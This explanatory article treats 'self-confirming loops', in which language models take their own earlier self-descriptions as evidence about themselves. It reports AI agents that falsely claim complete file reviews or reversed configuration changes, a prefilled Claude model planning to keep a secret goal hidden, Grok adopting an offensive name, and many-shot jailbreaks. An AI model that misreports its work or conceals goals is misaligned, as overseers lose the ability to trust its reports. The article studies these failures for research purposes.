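# Self-confirming loops: when a language model takes its own earlier outputs as evidence about itself

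## How a model's output becomes its input

In a self-confirming loop, a language model produces a statement about itself, later treats it as evidence, and so becomes more likely to produce similar statements, even though it has received no new information from outside. The loop can arise in chatbots and AI agents because, during a conversation, the model relies only on the text in its context, much of which it wrote itself.

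### Tokens, context and turns

A language model is a neural network that computes, for any stretch of text, how likely each possible next token is. A token is a word or part of a word. After "The cat sat on the", an example from Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, the likeliest next token might be "mat". Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, give the rule in a form equivalent to this:

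w(t+1) ~ p(w | w(1), …, w(t))

A language model's output becomes its input even within a single answer. Each token is drawn at random from a probability distribution that depends on all the tokens before it. The software adds the new token to the text, and the model computes a new distribution for the next one. To generate the last token of a 300-token reply, the model uses the 299 it has already generated as input, along with the prompt.

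Engineers call this random draw "sampling". A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens, and at ordinary settings the same question can get different answers on different runs. If a model has a 30% chance of calling itself cautious when a user asks what it is like, the same model will use the word in about three conversations out of ten, and everything it writes afterwards in those conversations will depend partly on that word.

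A model's context is all the text it reads when it produces its next output. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* compares context to working memory and distinguishes it from the training data. Most of Anthropic's current Claude models accept up to a million tokens of context.

Chat software lays the context out as a conversation. A system prompt comes first, with instructions from whoever deployed the model. User turns and assistant turns follow in alternation, each with a label for its role. Before the model writes reply number i, the input looks like this in the notation of Li and colleagues:

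[s, a(1), b(1), …, a(i−1), b(i−1), a(i)]

Here s is the system prompt, the a's are the user's messages, and the b's are the model's earlier replies, its self-generated history. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the interface keeps no state between requests, so by default the software resends the whole sequence for every reply. On recent Claude models, the history also includes the reasoning the model wrote before its earlier answers; older models discarded that reasoning.

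Developers can write earlier turns labeled "assistant" themselves, and the model reads them in the same position as its own. This text is called a prefill. (Anthropic uses the word only for the opening of a reply that the model has yet to finish, and Claude models after the 4.5 generation do not accept prefills of that kind.) A model's apparent history can therefore include a statement such as "I am reckless" that the model never produced.

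### Personas

Developers first train a model to predict a very large body of text. The resulting base model has no fixed character and continues each document in the voice of its likely author. Identifying the author makes the text easier to predict. When Understanding AI gave 143 words of a new article to the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, the model named the writer, although the article was newer than the model.

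*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) bases its definition of a persona on the hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. A chatbot's persona is the character it presents, which may come from training, from instructions, or from the conversation itself. *Persistent Personas* (2025), a study of long dialogues, includes a persona that comes from instructions, with a system message telling the model to be the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt.

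The usual helpful-assistant character comes from a second stage, post-training, in which developers adjust the model on example dialogues. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that the model still predicts text after this stage, but now predicts the speech of one particular character, the Assistant. On their account, each training example, a prompt x with a reply y, moves the Assistant towards the sort of character that would say y in response to x. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this picture is. If it is roughly right, the model can also infer what sort of character the Assistant is from its own earlier replies in a conversation.

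### Memory and compaction

When a conversation ends or outgrows the context, software can carry text forward in several ways, including a memory store. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, begins each session with an empty context and then loads two kinds of file, which Anthropic describes as instructions that people write and notes that the model writes for itself. It loads up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index to those notes into every new conversation before the user types anything. The notes are mostly about the user and the project, but according to Anthropic's guide to what loads at startup, they also cover "mistakes to avoid", and a note about those is close to a description of the model.

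Larger stores need retrieval, because only a few records fit into the context at once. The software typically converts each record into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then fetches the records whose numbers lie closest to those of the current query. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of such systems, describes the cycle with two equations, which simplify to:

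action(t) = π(input(t), R(memory(t), input(t)), goals(t))

memory(t+1) = U(memory(t), input(t), action(t), feedback(t))

In the first equation, R reads from memory and the model, π, chooses an action based partly on the result. In the second, U updates the memory based partly on that action. Du warns that one bad entry can contaminate the memory for many steps.

Compaction shortens a single conversation that has grown too long. In the version that Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes, the model replaces the older turns with a summary, while the most recent turns can stay word for word. Summarising loses detail. Du gives the example of an instruction never to call the production database directly, which survives the first round of summarising but is gone by the third. Other methods delete material outright. UK AISI's *Compaction*, documentation for the testing software of Britain's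 AI Security Institute, lists removing tool results and removing reasoning among the options. After tool results are removed, the model's statement "I ran the tests and they passed" can remain in the context without the test output.

### The loop in four steps

Suppose a research assistant has no search tool. A user asks it for the population of a town in 1900. The assistant gives a figure and, by chance, adds, "I always check my sources."

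1. **The model makes a statement about itself.** The sentence is common in human writing, which is reason enough for it to have some probability. The assistant has checked nothing.
2. **The software keeps the statement.** It stays in the conversation as part of an assistant turn. At the end of the session it may also go into memory, perhaps as "The assistant verifies its sources before answering."
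3. **The model reads the statement again and treats it as evidence.** The user asks a second question, and the context now contains a speaker who claims to check sources. "Treats as evidence" means only that the model's probabilities shift towards what such a speaker would write. It does not require the model to hold a belief.
4. **A similar statement becomes more likely.** The second answer ends with "As always, I've verified this." That sentence joins the first one in the context, and the cycle starts again with two statements where there had been one.

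After ten rounds the assistant has a consistent self-narrative, a body of text about its own character, abilities, history or past actions, but it has not consulted any outside source. The note in memory may be the most misleading part because its third-person wording resembles an observer's report. If the assistant had a search tool and the search log entered the context, its later statements could draw on outside information.

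Something like this may have happened on July 8, 2025, when the Grok bot on the social network X began posting antisemitic messages. A user asked whether it would rather go by "MechaHitler" or another offensive name, and it chose "MechaHitler". The post drew attention, and the bot, which had access to a live feed of posts on X, went on to use the name for itself in other conversations, which drew more attention. Understanding AI, which tells the story, notes that the version of Grok on the website of its developer, xAI, did not change in the same way, perhaps because it received no such feed. The case is not a pure loop, because users' reactions were new information of a sort and xAI blamed the original behaviour on an unauthorised change to the bot's instructions.

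### Claims about identity and claims about past behaviour

"I ran the tests" is a claim about past behaviour, unlike "I am cautious", which is a claim about identity. A log can show whether the claim about behaviour is true, because agent software records every command the model issues and every result that comes back.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) asked agents running on twelve models to review sets of files, such as a code repository or a collection of proofs, and compared each final report with the record of what the agent had opened. The standard was lenient, since one distinctive line from a file was enough for the file to count. Even so, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Of those runs, 52.8% ended with an explicit claim to have reviewed everything, and another 27.5% did not mention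 the gap. The record that contradicted these reports was in the agents' own context. The experiment stops at the final report, so it shows how often agents produce false reports that could feed a loop, but not what happens when a model reads those reports again.

*What Breaks When LLMs Code* (2026), a catalogue of failures by coding assistants, describes an agent that repeatedly claimed to have reversed an unauthorised configuration change when it had not. A loop could explain the repetition, but one persistent cause could equally have produced the false claim afresh each time.

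Logs do not record traits such as caution, and a model's descriptions of itself vary with how people ask for them. *Who Put the I in AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which a chat-trained model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers to a direct question. When the researchers asked it for a diary entry as itself, it described a human life in 24 of 25 entries, with walks by the river and jogs through the park. These counts show that a single self-description is weak evidence about the system that produced it. They are not enough to support the paper's stronger conclusion that the "I" in such text does not refer to the model at all.

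Identity claims can be checked. *Who Put the I in AI* tests them against each other, and *Self-CTRL* (2026) tests them against conduct, using a training method that compares a model's explanation of its behaviour with separately sampled examples of that behaviour. A tester could also give a model fifty risky requests and count how often it holds back. But the tester has to decide what counts as holding back, and a model in an ordinary conversation has no such results to read. An identity claim can therefore circulate for longer than a behaviour claim before anything contradicts it. "I always check my sources" falls between the two because it is phrased as a character trait but implies specific actions that a log could show never took place.

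### Look-alikes and how to separate them

A model can repeat itself, or change over a conversation, without a loop being the cause. The test for a loop is whether changing the earlier statement would change the later one. In the invented example, a tester would replace "I always check my sources" with a neutral sentence, keep everything else the same, and see whether "As always, I've verified this" still appeared at the same rate.

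Instructions can lose influence as a conversation grows. Li, Liu and colleagues had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts, such as an instruction to always reply in French, and tested in each round whether one copy still followed its prompt. LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5, both now old models, followed their prompts markedly less within eight rounds. The researchers suspected attention decay, in which the share of the network's attention that goes to the system prompt drops from one turn to the next. A model can stop replying in French this way without ever having said anything about itself, and editing its self-descriptions would not fix the problem.

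Agreement with a user who pushes can also look like a self-confirming loop. If a user insists that the assistant is unusually careful and the assistant concedes, the user's message caused the concession, which should disappear when the pressure does. But the two mechanisms can operate together. Understanding AI describes how one sycophantic reply in the context makes a second more likely, and then a third. This is one proposed route to persona drift, the gradual change of character that *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracks inside several models.

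A model that gives the wrong date for a treaty twice may have learned that date in training, in which case changing its first answer would not change the second. Or it may repeat the first answer because that answer is in its context. This is carry-over, where a behaviour becomes more likely in one turn because it occurred in an earlier one. A self-confirming loop requires carry-over, but the statement must also be about the model itself, so a repeated error about a treaty is not a loop.

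A stable trained trait shows up in fresh conversations, where the model has no earlier outputs to repeat. For example, when asked a single question about why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our biology". Marks and colleagues attribute such language to the many human personas in the training text.

Because sampling is random, one altered conversation is weak evidence, so the comparison must be between rates over many runs. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, replaying conversations with the model's earlier replies changed to "Acknowledged", but they scored task performance, not self-description. A difference in rates shows that the later statement depends on the earlier one, but not that the dependence is a mistake. If the earlier statement accurately reported a test run whose output is no longer in the context,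 the model has good reason to rely on it.

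## When a model's own words are evidence about itself, and when they are not

Whether a sentence is evidence depends on what caused it. A witness's report of a crash can be good evidence because the crash led the witness to make it. If a model samples the same report at random, it is no evidence, because the model might have produced it whether or not there was a crash. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a report from the AI company DeepMind, describes this difference mathematically. The report is about machines that imitate experts, but its argument also applies to a model that describes itself.

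### The prize and the frog

One of two closed boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, with both arrangements equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of the expert's games, which show the box opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand. Here θ is the prize's location, a is the opened box and o is its contents.

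As a spectator, the model does well. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. When the expert opens box 1, the model can infer where the prize is:

P(θ=1 | a=1) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) = 1

It predicts a prize and is right every time.

Then the model plays the game itself, without access to θ. It imitates the expert by sampling from its own prediction of what the expert would do, which amounts to flipping a coin. If it picks box 1 and processes this choice as it processed the expert's, the same formula gives probability 1 that the prize is in box 1. The same would happen with box 2, yet the model finds the frog half the time. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

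The mistake comes from conditioning on the choice, which means updating as if someone else had made it. The alternative is to intervene, written do(a), which means treating the choice as the model's own act. Intervening removes the link from θ to a, because the prize's location did not affect the coin flip. The model's probability for box 1 therefore stays at 1/2, and so does its forecast of a prize.

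After the box is open, the two posteriors (the updated probabilities for θ) are:

Conditioning: P(θ | a, o) = P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a) / Σ P(θ′) · P(a | θ′) · P(o | θ′, a)

Intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) = P(θ) · P(o | θ, a) / Σ P(θ′) · P(o | θ′, a)

The sums run over both possible locations, θ′. The second formula omits P(a | θ), the probability that an informed expert would open box a if the prize were at θ, because that probability has no bearing on a coin flip. It keeps the term for the box's contents, so the model can still learn from the result of its action. If the model opens box 1 and finds the frog, the second formula correctly puts the prize in box 2. The first formula gives 0/0, because the expert it describes never opens the wrong box.

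The problem remains even when the expert sometimes errs. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambling machine with five arms, where the expert picks the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best arm pays out on 75% of pulls and the others on 25%. In one run, an imitator that treated its own choices as evidence pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although arm 1 was the best and arm 3 paid only five times. Each pull of arm 3 multiplied the odds that it, rather than any given other arm, was the best by 0.6/0.1, or 6. A failure to pay multiplied those odds by 0.25/0.75, or 1/3, so even a losing pull doubled them. When the imitator treated its choices as interventions, the factor of 6 disappeared, and in all three runs it was mostly pulling arm 1 by the end.

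Imitation can go wrong in a similar way in self-driving cars. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives the example of a system that sees the dashboard as well as the road and learns to brake whenever the brake light is already on. When a human is driving, there is some reason to brake when the light is on, but when the system is driving, the light may be on only because the system has just braked.

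### From boxes to characters

In a chat, the words that the model generates are its actions and the user's words are its observations. Suppose the user supplies the first word, the model the second and the user the third. Let θ stand for anything the people who wrote the training text knew and the model does not. According to Ortega and colleagues, the correct posterior then includes a term for each of the user's words but none for the model's own:

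P(θ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) ∝ P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂) · P(x₁ | θ) · P(θ)

The model's word x₂ still appears in the first term because the user's next word may be a reaction to it. If a user replies "No, you didn't check that", the reply is new evidence about what the model did.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) gives a simple example. A model that is uncertain who wrote a research paper guesses "Maxwell". Its next prediction is based on text that names Maxwell as the author. Human writers who name an author usually know who it is, so the model becomes more confident that Maxwell wrote the paper.

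Douglas and colleagues also noticed that the hidden fact can be the identity of the agent itself. They describe a game in which a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. The best plan is to pick three diamonds, which always wins. An opening heart wins half the time, and any other sequence loses. But a model that learns from players who choose at random, and then imitates the winners, opens with a heart two times out of three. Random players who open with a diamond usually spoil the sequence later, so the model treats an opening diamond as a sign that the player is about to blunder. It doesn't account for the fact that it will choose the later moves itself.

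A self-description can have the same effect. Suppose a model could be writing either of two characters, with even odds. At a certain point in a conversation, character A says "I double-check" with probability 0.6 and character B with probability 0.3. The model samples the sentence, then conditions on it:

P(A | "I double-check") = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.30 / 0.45 = 2/3

The model drew the sentence "I double-check" from a blend of characters A and B, with probability 0.45, and nothing outside the model had settled which one was speaking. Intervening, which treats the sentence as the model's own output rather than as evidence about the speaker, leaves the probability of A at 1/2. Conditioning on the sentence as evidence raises it to 2/3, which would be right if the model were reading a transcript of a stranger who really was A or B. If the characters' habits stay the same,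 the chance of another "I double-check" is 0.50 after conditioning and 0.45 after intervening. The effect of one update is small, but repeated updates can add up.

Conditioning does not favor the careful character on average. If the model does not say the sentence, the probability of A falls to 0.20/0.55, or about 36%. Weighted by how often each case occurs, the two results average exactly 1/2. Conditioning instead makes conversations diverge, raising the probability of A in some and lowering it in others only because of random sampling.

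### The argument, premise by premise

The argument for a self-confirming loop can be set out in four lines:

1. The model is uncertain which character it is writing.
2. It samples a sentence that one of those characters might say.
3. It updates on the sentence as if it had observed someone else say it.
4. So its confidence in one character rises without warrant.

"Uncertain" here means only that the model's probabilities are spread over several characters. Marks and colleagues hold that post-training still leaves a distribution over versions of the Assistant. Chance and the text of the conversation then affect which version appears. The width of this distribution affects how much a statement can shift it. If training has already given character A a probability of 99%, the same "I double-check" raises it only to about 99.5%. *On the functional self of LLMs*, a proposal for research on whether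 models have a stable character, lays out three possibilities: a model may have a self that differs from its assistant character, it may have absorbed the assistant character completely, or it may have no consistent self. A loop would have little effect on a model that had fully absorbed one character, and the most effect on a model with no consistent self. The width probably also varies by trait, since developers work harder on whether an assistant refuses dangerous requests than on whether it says it double-checks.

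Instructions can remove the uncertainty too. In the box game, a model that can see where the prize is gets the same answer whether it conditions on its own choice or treats that choice as an intervention, because the choice adds no information about the prize's location. A detailed system prompt that assigns character A would have much the same effect. Ortega and colleagues expect the delusion to be negligible when the observations provide enough information about the hidden facts.

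The claim about sampling is close to certain. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, explains why with a guessing game. A user asks a model to choose a number secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run has the same text up to that point, so the model is in the same state. If different runs later reveal different numbers, the difference arose when the software drew the answer. Similarly, if a model calls itself a double-checker in one conversation but not in an otherwise identical one, it had the same character, or mixture of characters, in both until the draw. However, the network produces the probabilities used in the draw, so the model's description of itself can still be evidence about the network.

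It is harder to establish whether models treat a sampled sentence as an observation. The role labels in the context would allow a model to learn to weigh its own words and the user's differently, and whether models do so is a separate empirical question. But one sentence in the model's own voice can have a large effect. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers interrupted an agent's reasoning about its next move on a grid and added a sentence. The sentence said that the agent had looked at the grid again, which it had not, and that its second-favorite move was correct. The agent's preferred move switched in every case where it had given its original choice a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 95%. Comparison with a neutral sentence of similar form indicates that most of the effect came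 from the sentence's content. The experiment measured moves on a grid, not identity, but the sentence that changed the agent's choice was a false report of its own past behavior.

Marks and colleagues describe a case that does concern identity. They prefilled Claude Opus 4's reasoning with the start of a sentence about hiding a secret goal. The model completed it with the goal of making paperclips, a cliché of stories about dangerous AI, and then planned to keep the goal secret. Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that training had given the model that goal. A single completion is little evidence of how often this happens, but it shows a model building on a self-description it did not start.

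A simpler explanation for such results is copying. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that agents based on small models repeat a tool call that has just failed, even when the feedback about the failure is perfect. It also cites earlier work showing that a sentence becomes more likely the more often it appears in the context. A model could therefore repeat "I double-check" without inferring anything about character A. One way to tell inference from copying is to check whether the sentence also brings out A's other habits, such as a cautious tone or more requests for clarification. Inference should have this effect, whereas copying should only produce more of the same words.

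Models also sometimes contradict what they have just written. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its reasoning that it does, began its answer by saying that it doesn't, and then apologized and reversed itself. Marks and colleagues suspect that the model has a strong bias towards answering "no" to such questions. A model's earlier words are therefore only one of several influences on what it writes next, and training can change how strong that influence is. Douglas and colleagues trained a small network on the games of experts who knew the code to a padlock. Their measure of self-delusion fell from 1.39 to 0.18 after the network also trained on its own games, while its success rate hardly changed. A modern assistant that has trained extensively on its own outputs may therefore condition on them less than a base model does, but the padlock game can't settle this because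 it was a toy problem that did not involve identity.

The fourth line is true in the example with A and B, where no fact about the character existed before the sentence. Whether the same is true of a real assistant depends on what a model's character is.

### A character to infer, or a self-model to form

Marks and colleagues hold, in what they call the persona selection model, that training selects among characters and a conversation continues that selection. They use this to explain "many-shot jailbreaks", in which a user fills the context with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. On their account, the examples are overwhelming evidence that this particular Assistant complies with everything. Similarly, once a reply has begun compliantly, the most likely continuation is from an Assistant that is complying.

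The calculation with A and B is a small example of this account, with a set of characters, a prior and an update. Although the name "persona selection model" suggests otherwise, Marks and colleagues do not claim that the Assistant is one coherent character across all conversations or that a language model always stays in character.

*The Artificial Self*, a post that accompanies a research paper on identity in AI systems, disputes the view that a model works out who it is by selecting from a fixed list of personalities. People infer who they are from their existing idea of themselves, evidence about what they have done, and reflection on both, and the post argues that it would be odd to describe this as narrowing down such a list. The same holds for AI systems, whose self-models (their working descriptions of what they are) cause behavior. When someone asks a model about its preferences,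 there may be no answer until the model gives one. According to the post, some self-models will probably be unstable, and others will probably sustain themselves once formed.

The two accounts disagree about what existed before the model spoke. If there was already a character to infer, the sentence "I double-check" can be good or bad evidence about it, and the move from 1/2 to 2/3 is a calculable error. If the sentence instead helps form a self-model that then guides the model's conduct, it partly creates the fact it describes. On this view, the self-model can still be wrong if it doesn't match the system, for example if it includes a habit of checking sources but the system has no search tool.

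The accounts make nearly the same prediction for a single conversation, that an early self-description will influence later behavior. Their predictions would differ for a self-description unlike anything in the training text. Persona selection implies that the model would adopt the most similar familiar character, while *The Artificial Self* allows for something new.

The post also reports that models generally prefer coherent identities, which would help reflection correct a bad self-model. A follow-up, *incoherent ai identities can also be stable*, found exceptions. Models given a self-contradictory identity in their system prompt could keep preferring it even when they could switch to a coherent one. The pattern was weaker but still present in more capable models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Since a model can apparently keep a self-description that contradicts itself, persistence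 is a poor reason to believe a self-description.

A third possibility is that self-models have no effect on behavior. *On the functional self of LLMs* describes this as surprising if true, but plausible. The model's statements about itself would then influence only its later statements, so a self-confirming loop could still form, but it would not change how the model acts.

### Fixed dispositions

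Suppose there are two networks. In fresh conversations, one calls itself a double-checker 60% of the time and the other 30% of the time, and a model can't tell which one it is. If the model now calls itself a double-checker, it should raise its probability of being the first network from 1/2 to 2/3. The numbers are the same as before, but this time the update is correct because the probability of producing that sentence depended on which network the model is. Treating the sentence as an intervention cuts only links that were absent when the model acted, so this link remains.

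A model's own outputs can be good evidence about itself, which is a serious objection to any rule that a model should never learn from them. The objection matters because models often cannot look up their own dispositions directly. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models are bad at estimating what they would have decided under different circumstances. Its remedy is to let the model send the altered question to a fresh copy of itself and read the reply, which is the model's own output and excellent evidence of what it would have decided. Other research cited in the paper has found that models have some ability to report on their own internal states. The better that ability becomes, the less a model needs to learn about itself from its outputs.

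Some evidence also suggests that stable hidden quantities lie behind what models say. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) treats a model's degree of belief in a claim as one hidden number that accounts for several of its responses. Once that number was known, whether the claim was true made little further difference to the responses of capable models. The study concerned beliefs about the world, but a disposition such as caution could work in the same way.

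This defense is more limited than it may seem, because the sentence is evidence that the model tends to say "I double-check", which is different from tending to double-check. The two tendencies may well go together in the people who wrote the training text, but the connection looks weak in AI agents, since many of the agents in the study by Smyth and colleagues claimed complete reviews that they had not carried out.

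When a model describes itself in a fresh conversation, its reply reflects the network and the question. Late in a long conversation, its reply also reflects everything already in the context, including its earlier self-descriptions, so it cannot count as a second independent sample of the model's disposition.

### Choices that create the fact

The other major objection is that a statement may bring about what it describes. Ortega and colleagues allow for this with a small change to the box game. Suppose the choice comes first and the prize then goes into whichever box the player picked. A player who picks box 1 at random can be certain that the prize is there:

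P(θ=1 | do(a=1)) = P(θ=1 | a=1) = 1

The order of cause and effect has changed, while the player's mind has stayed the same. So we need to know the causal order before deciding whether a model's confidence in its own words is a delusion.

Shkolnikov tested a case of this kind by asking two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to secretly choose one of ten numbered options and answer only "DONE". When the models later had to say which option they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten. Repeated questions from the same game could produce 3, then 7, then 1. The models had not made a choice, so the changing answers did not mean that a choice was drifting. When the context instead stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%.

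In another condition, Shkolnikov let the software sample a choice and then put it into the conversation's history. The model's preference then followed that choice in about 99% of branches (separate continuations of the same conversation). Although the draw was random, there was a chosen option afterwards, so the model was right to stick to it.

If the model in the experiment answers "I chose option 7" when asked, 7 is its choice for the rest of the game, but the past tense wrongly implies that it had settled on 7 before the question. The models also gave reasons for choices that had come from a random draw, producing explanations to fit them. When the researcher had supplied both a choice and a reason beforehand, the models reported the supplied reason, so they could recall a reason if one existed.

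Similarly, a novelist who gives a detective a limp on page 3 has made it true that the detective limps, and later pages should be consistent with that. Conditioning gives a model this kind of consistency. In the example with A and B, sampling each sentence given all the earlier ones produces the same range of texts as picking a character at random at the start and writing everything in that character's voice. If the model treated each of its earlier sentences as an intervention, and nothing else in the context favored either character, it would in effect pick again for each sentence. The speaker might double-check everything in one line and be proud of never checking in the next. Conditioning is therefore the right method for writing a consistent character. It leads to delusion when the model draws conclusions about facts that the writing did not settle, such as which box holds the prize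 or whether anyone ran the tests.

Whether a model can help make a statement true by saying it depends on what the statement is about. "Call me Robin" is true once the model goes by that name. "I'll keep my answers short" becomes true if the answers that follow are short, and saying it makes that more likely. But repeating "I ran the tests" can't change whether the model ran them, and repeating "I can see your calendar" can't give a system access to a calendar. Later text may agree with these claims and make them look better supported than they are.

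Claims about traits are the difficult case because they concern both past and future behavior. Suppose an assistant with a working search tool says "I double-check." If saying so makes it double-check more often, it has helped make the claim true for the rest of the conversation, though the claim may still be false about its earlier answers. If the assistant repeats the claim more often but searches as rarely as before, the claim only looks true. Counting its searches with and without the sentence in the conversation would show which has happened.

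## How repetition turns one statement into apparent proof

If a model reads its own "I double-check" as if a stranger had written it, the probability it assigns to the careful character A rises from 1/2 to 2/3. One such update is a minor problem, but the sentence stays in the context, and once the model writes a second one, it may count both as evidence.

### The arithmetic of compounding

Repeated updates are easiest to follow as odds. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. For "I double-check", with its probabilities of 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B, the ratio is 2. From even odds, n statements give:

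P(A) = 2ⁿ / (2ⁿ + 1)

One statement gives 67%, three give 89% and five give 97%. Whether those figures are right depends on where the statements came from:

| Number of statements | Separate remarks by a stranger | One remark and its copies | The model's own random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 50% |
| 3 | 89% | 67% | 50% |
| 5 | 97% | 67% | 50% |

The answer of 97% is correct if the stranger decides afresh each time whether to say the sentence. If the stranger says it once and then repeats it out of habit, and A and B are equally prone to such habits, each repeat has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the answer stays at 67%. Treating the repeats as independent evidence would count the first statement several times. The model's own random draws are not evidence, so its answer should be 50%, but a model in a self-confirming loop reaches 97%.

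With these numbers, only about 4% of conversations would begin with five statements in a row. Each missed opportunity to say the sentence multiplies the odds of A by 0.4/0.7, which cancels most of the effect of one statement. But if a conversation goes on long enough, conditioning pushes the probability of A close to 0 or 1. The sentence ends up appearing 60% of the time in half of all conversations and 30% of the time in the other half.

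The model's confidence in A also grows faster than its tendency to repeat the statement. After five statements, the probability of A is 97%, but the chance of another "I double-check" has risen only from 45% to 59%, and it can never exceed 60%.

### Pólya's urn

Pólya's urn allows more than two outcomes, unlike the example with A and B. According to *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, the mathematician George Pólya used it to model the spread of infectious disease, among other things. An urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it along with another ball of the same color, and repeats the process. Suppose red stands for the statement "I'm cautious" and black for "I'm bold". The urn then represents the context, and each draw adds a statement to it.

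If the first ball is red, two of the three balls in the urn are now red, so the chance of another red is 2/3. After five reds in a row it is 6/7. Even so, the process favors neither color. With r red balls among N, the expected share of red after the next draw is:

(r/N) × (r+1)/(N+1) + (1 − r/N) × r/(N+1) = r/N

The share of red in the urn is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its current value. Over many urns the average share of red therefore stays at 1/2, and the fiftieth ball is as likely to be red as the first. *A Polya Urn Document Language Model for Improved Information Retrieval* (2015) describes the draws as identically distributed but not independent.

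Each urn, however, settles on its own share of red, perhaps 12% in one and 71% in another. All final shares are equally likely. Franchini (2025) explains in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* that the draws follow the same pattern as if someone had first picked a probability of red at random and then made each draw independently with that probability. This is usually called lock-in, a term from economics for settling on one outcome early and by chance, then keeping it. The first draw moves the share from 50% to 67% or 33%, while the hundredth moves it by less than one percentage point. An urn whose first drawn ball is red ends up mostly red three times out of four.

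Someone who saw only one urn late in the process would find that red was consistently drawn more often and might look for a reason, but the only reason is the early draws. A user who has one long conversation with an assistant is in the same position.

Now suppose that each ball goes back with three more of its color, as if every statement counted three times. The first draw moves the share to 80% or 20%. The average share over many urns is still 1/2, but the outcomes are more extreme. One color ends up with more than 90% of the balls in about 53% of urns, compared with 20% when each draw adds one ball. The first ball matches the eventual majority about 86% of the time instead of 75%.

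### What gives the drift a direction

Lock-in cannot explain a change that goes the same way in most conversations, such as assistants generally becoming surer of their own thoroughness, so something else must bias the process in that direction.

Unequal weights would make the urn drift toward one color. If it starts with one red and one black ball, and a red draw adds two red balls while a black draw adds one black ball, the expected share of red after the first draw is 13/24, or 54%. In the long run, red takes over almost completely. A context would drift toward claims of diligence in the same way if they influenced later text more than admissions of a gap did.

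The process also tilts toward the likelier option if that option comes up more often than its probability implies. In the urns Franchini reviews, the chance of drawing red can be any function of the current share of red, and the share tends to rise wherever that chance exceeds it. In one example, each newcomer looks at three earlier choices at random and follows the majority with probability p and the minority otherwise. An even split is stable if p is below 5/6. At p = 0.9, one option's share tends to grow to about 85%.

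Ordinary sampling settings have a similar effect. A temperature of τ raises every probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, so a lead of two to one becomes four to one, and an option with a 67% chance comes up 80% of the time. *Emergence of linguistic conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2018) describes urns with such an exponent. The colors even out when the exponent is below 1, and a single color comes to dominate when it is above 1. An exponent of exactly 1 gives Pólya's urn. Greedy decoding is the extreme case. It always takes the likeliest token, so the first color to take the lead keeps it permanently.

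These settings amplify whichever answer is already more likely. They shift the average over many conversations only if the same answer starts out more likely in all of them. For example, if a model has a 60% chance of calling itself cautious, greedy decoding makes it do so every time. A slight preference from training can therefore turn into a drift in one direction.

Another common setting, top-p, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.9, and discards the rest. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) proves that this can remove every way out of a repetition. Once one token's probability reaches the threshold, it is the only candidate left. In Pólya's urn, eight reds in a row would be enough for a threshold of 0.9, because nine of the ten balls would then be red. When the model samples from the full distribution, other tokens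 remain possible, but a loop can still last a long time. If each repetition has a 99% chance of leading to another, the loop continues for 99 more repetitions on average.

Chen and Wang gave eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters passages repeated up to 200 times. With top-p at 0.9, the models could not leave the loop during the last ten repetitions for between 71% and 100% of the passages. With full sampling, they always could. When the models wrote freely under default settings, loops were more common in structured output than in prose. Qwen3-4B looped in 21% of structured generations and 0% of prose, and Llama 3.1 8B looped in 16% of structured generations and 7% of prose. All of these loops were word for word. A model that describes itself in slightly different words each time has many more ways to leave the loop, so these figures are at the high end of what to expect for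 self-descriptions.

### Do models' predictions keep a constant average?

If a model's predictions formed a martingale, adding its own output to the context would not change them on average. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, illustrate this with a drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. The company running the trial asks a language model to make up the other 50. The invented results add no information about the drug, so the model's prediction for the next real patient, averaged over many attempts, should be the same with or without them. If the average changes, the model has in effect treated its own inventions as new evidence, which Falck and colleagues call an introspective hallucination.

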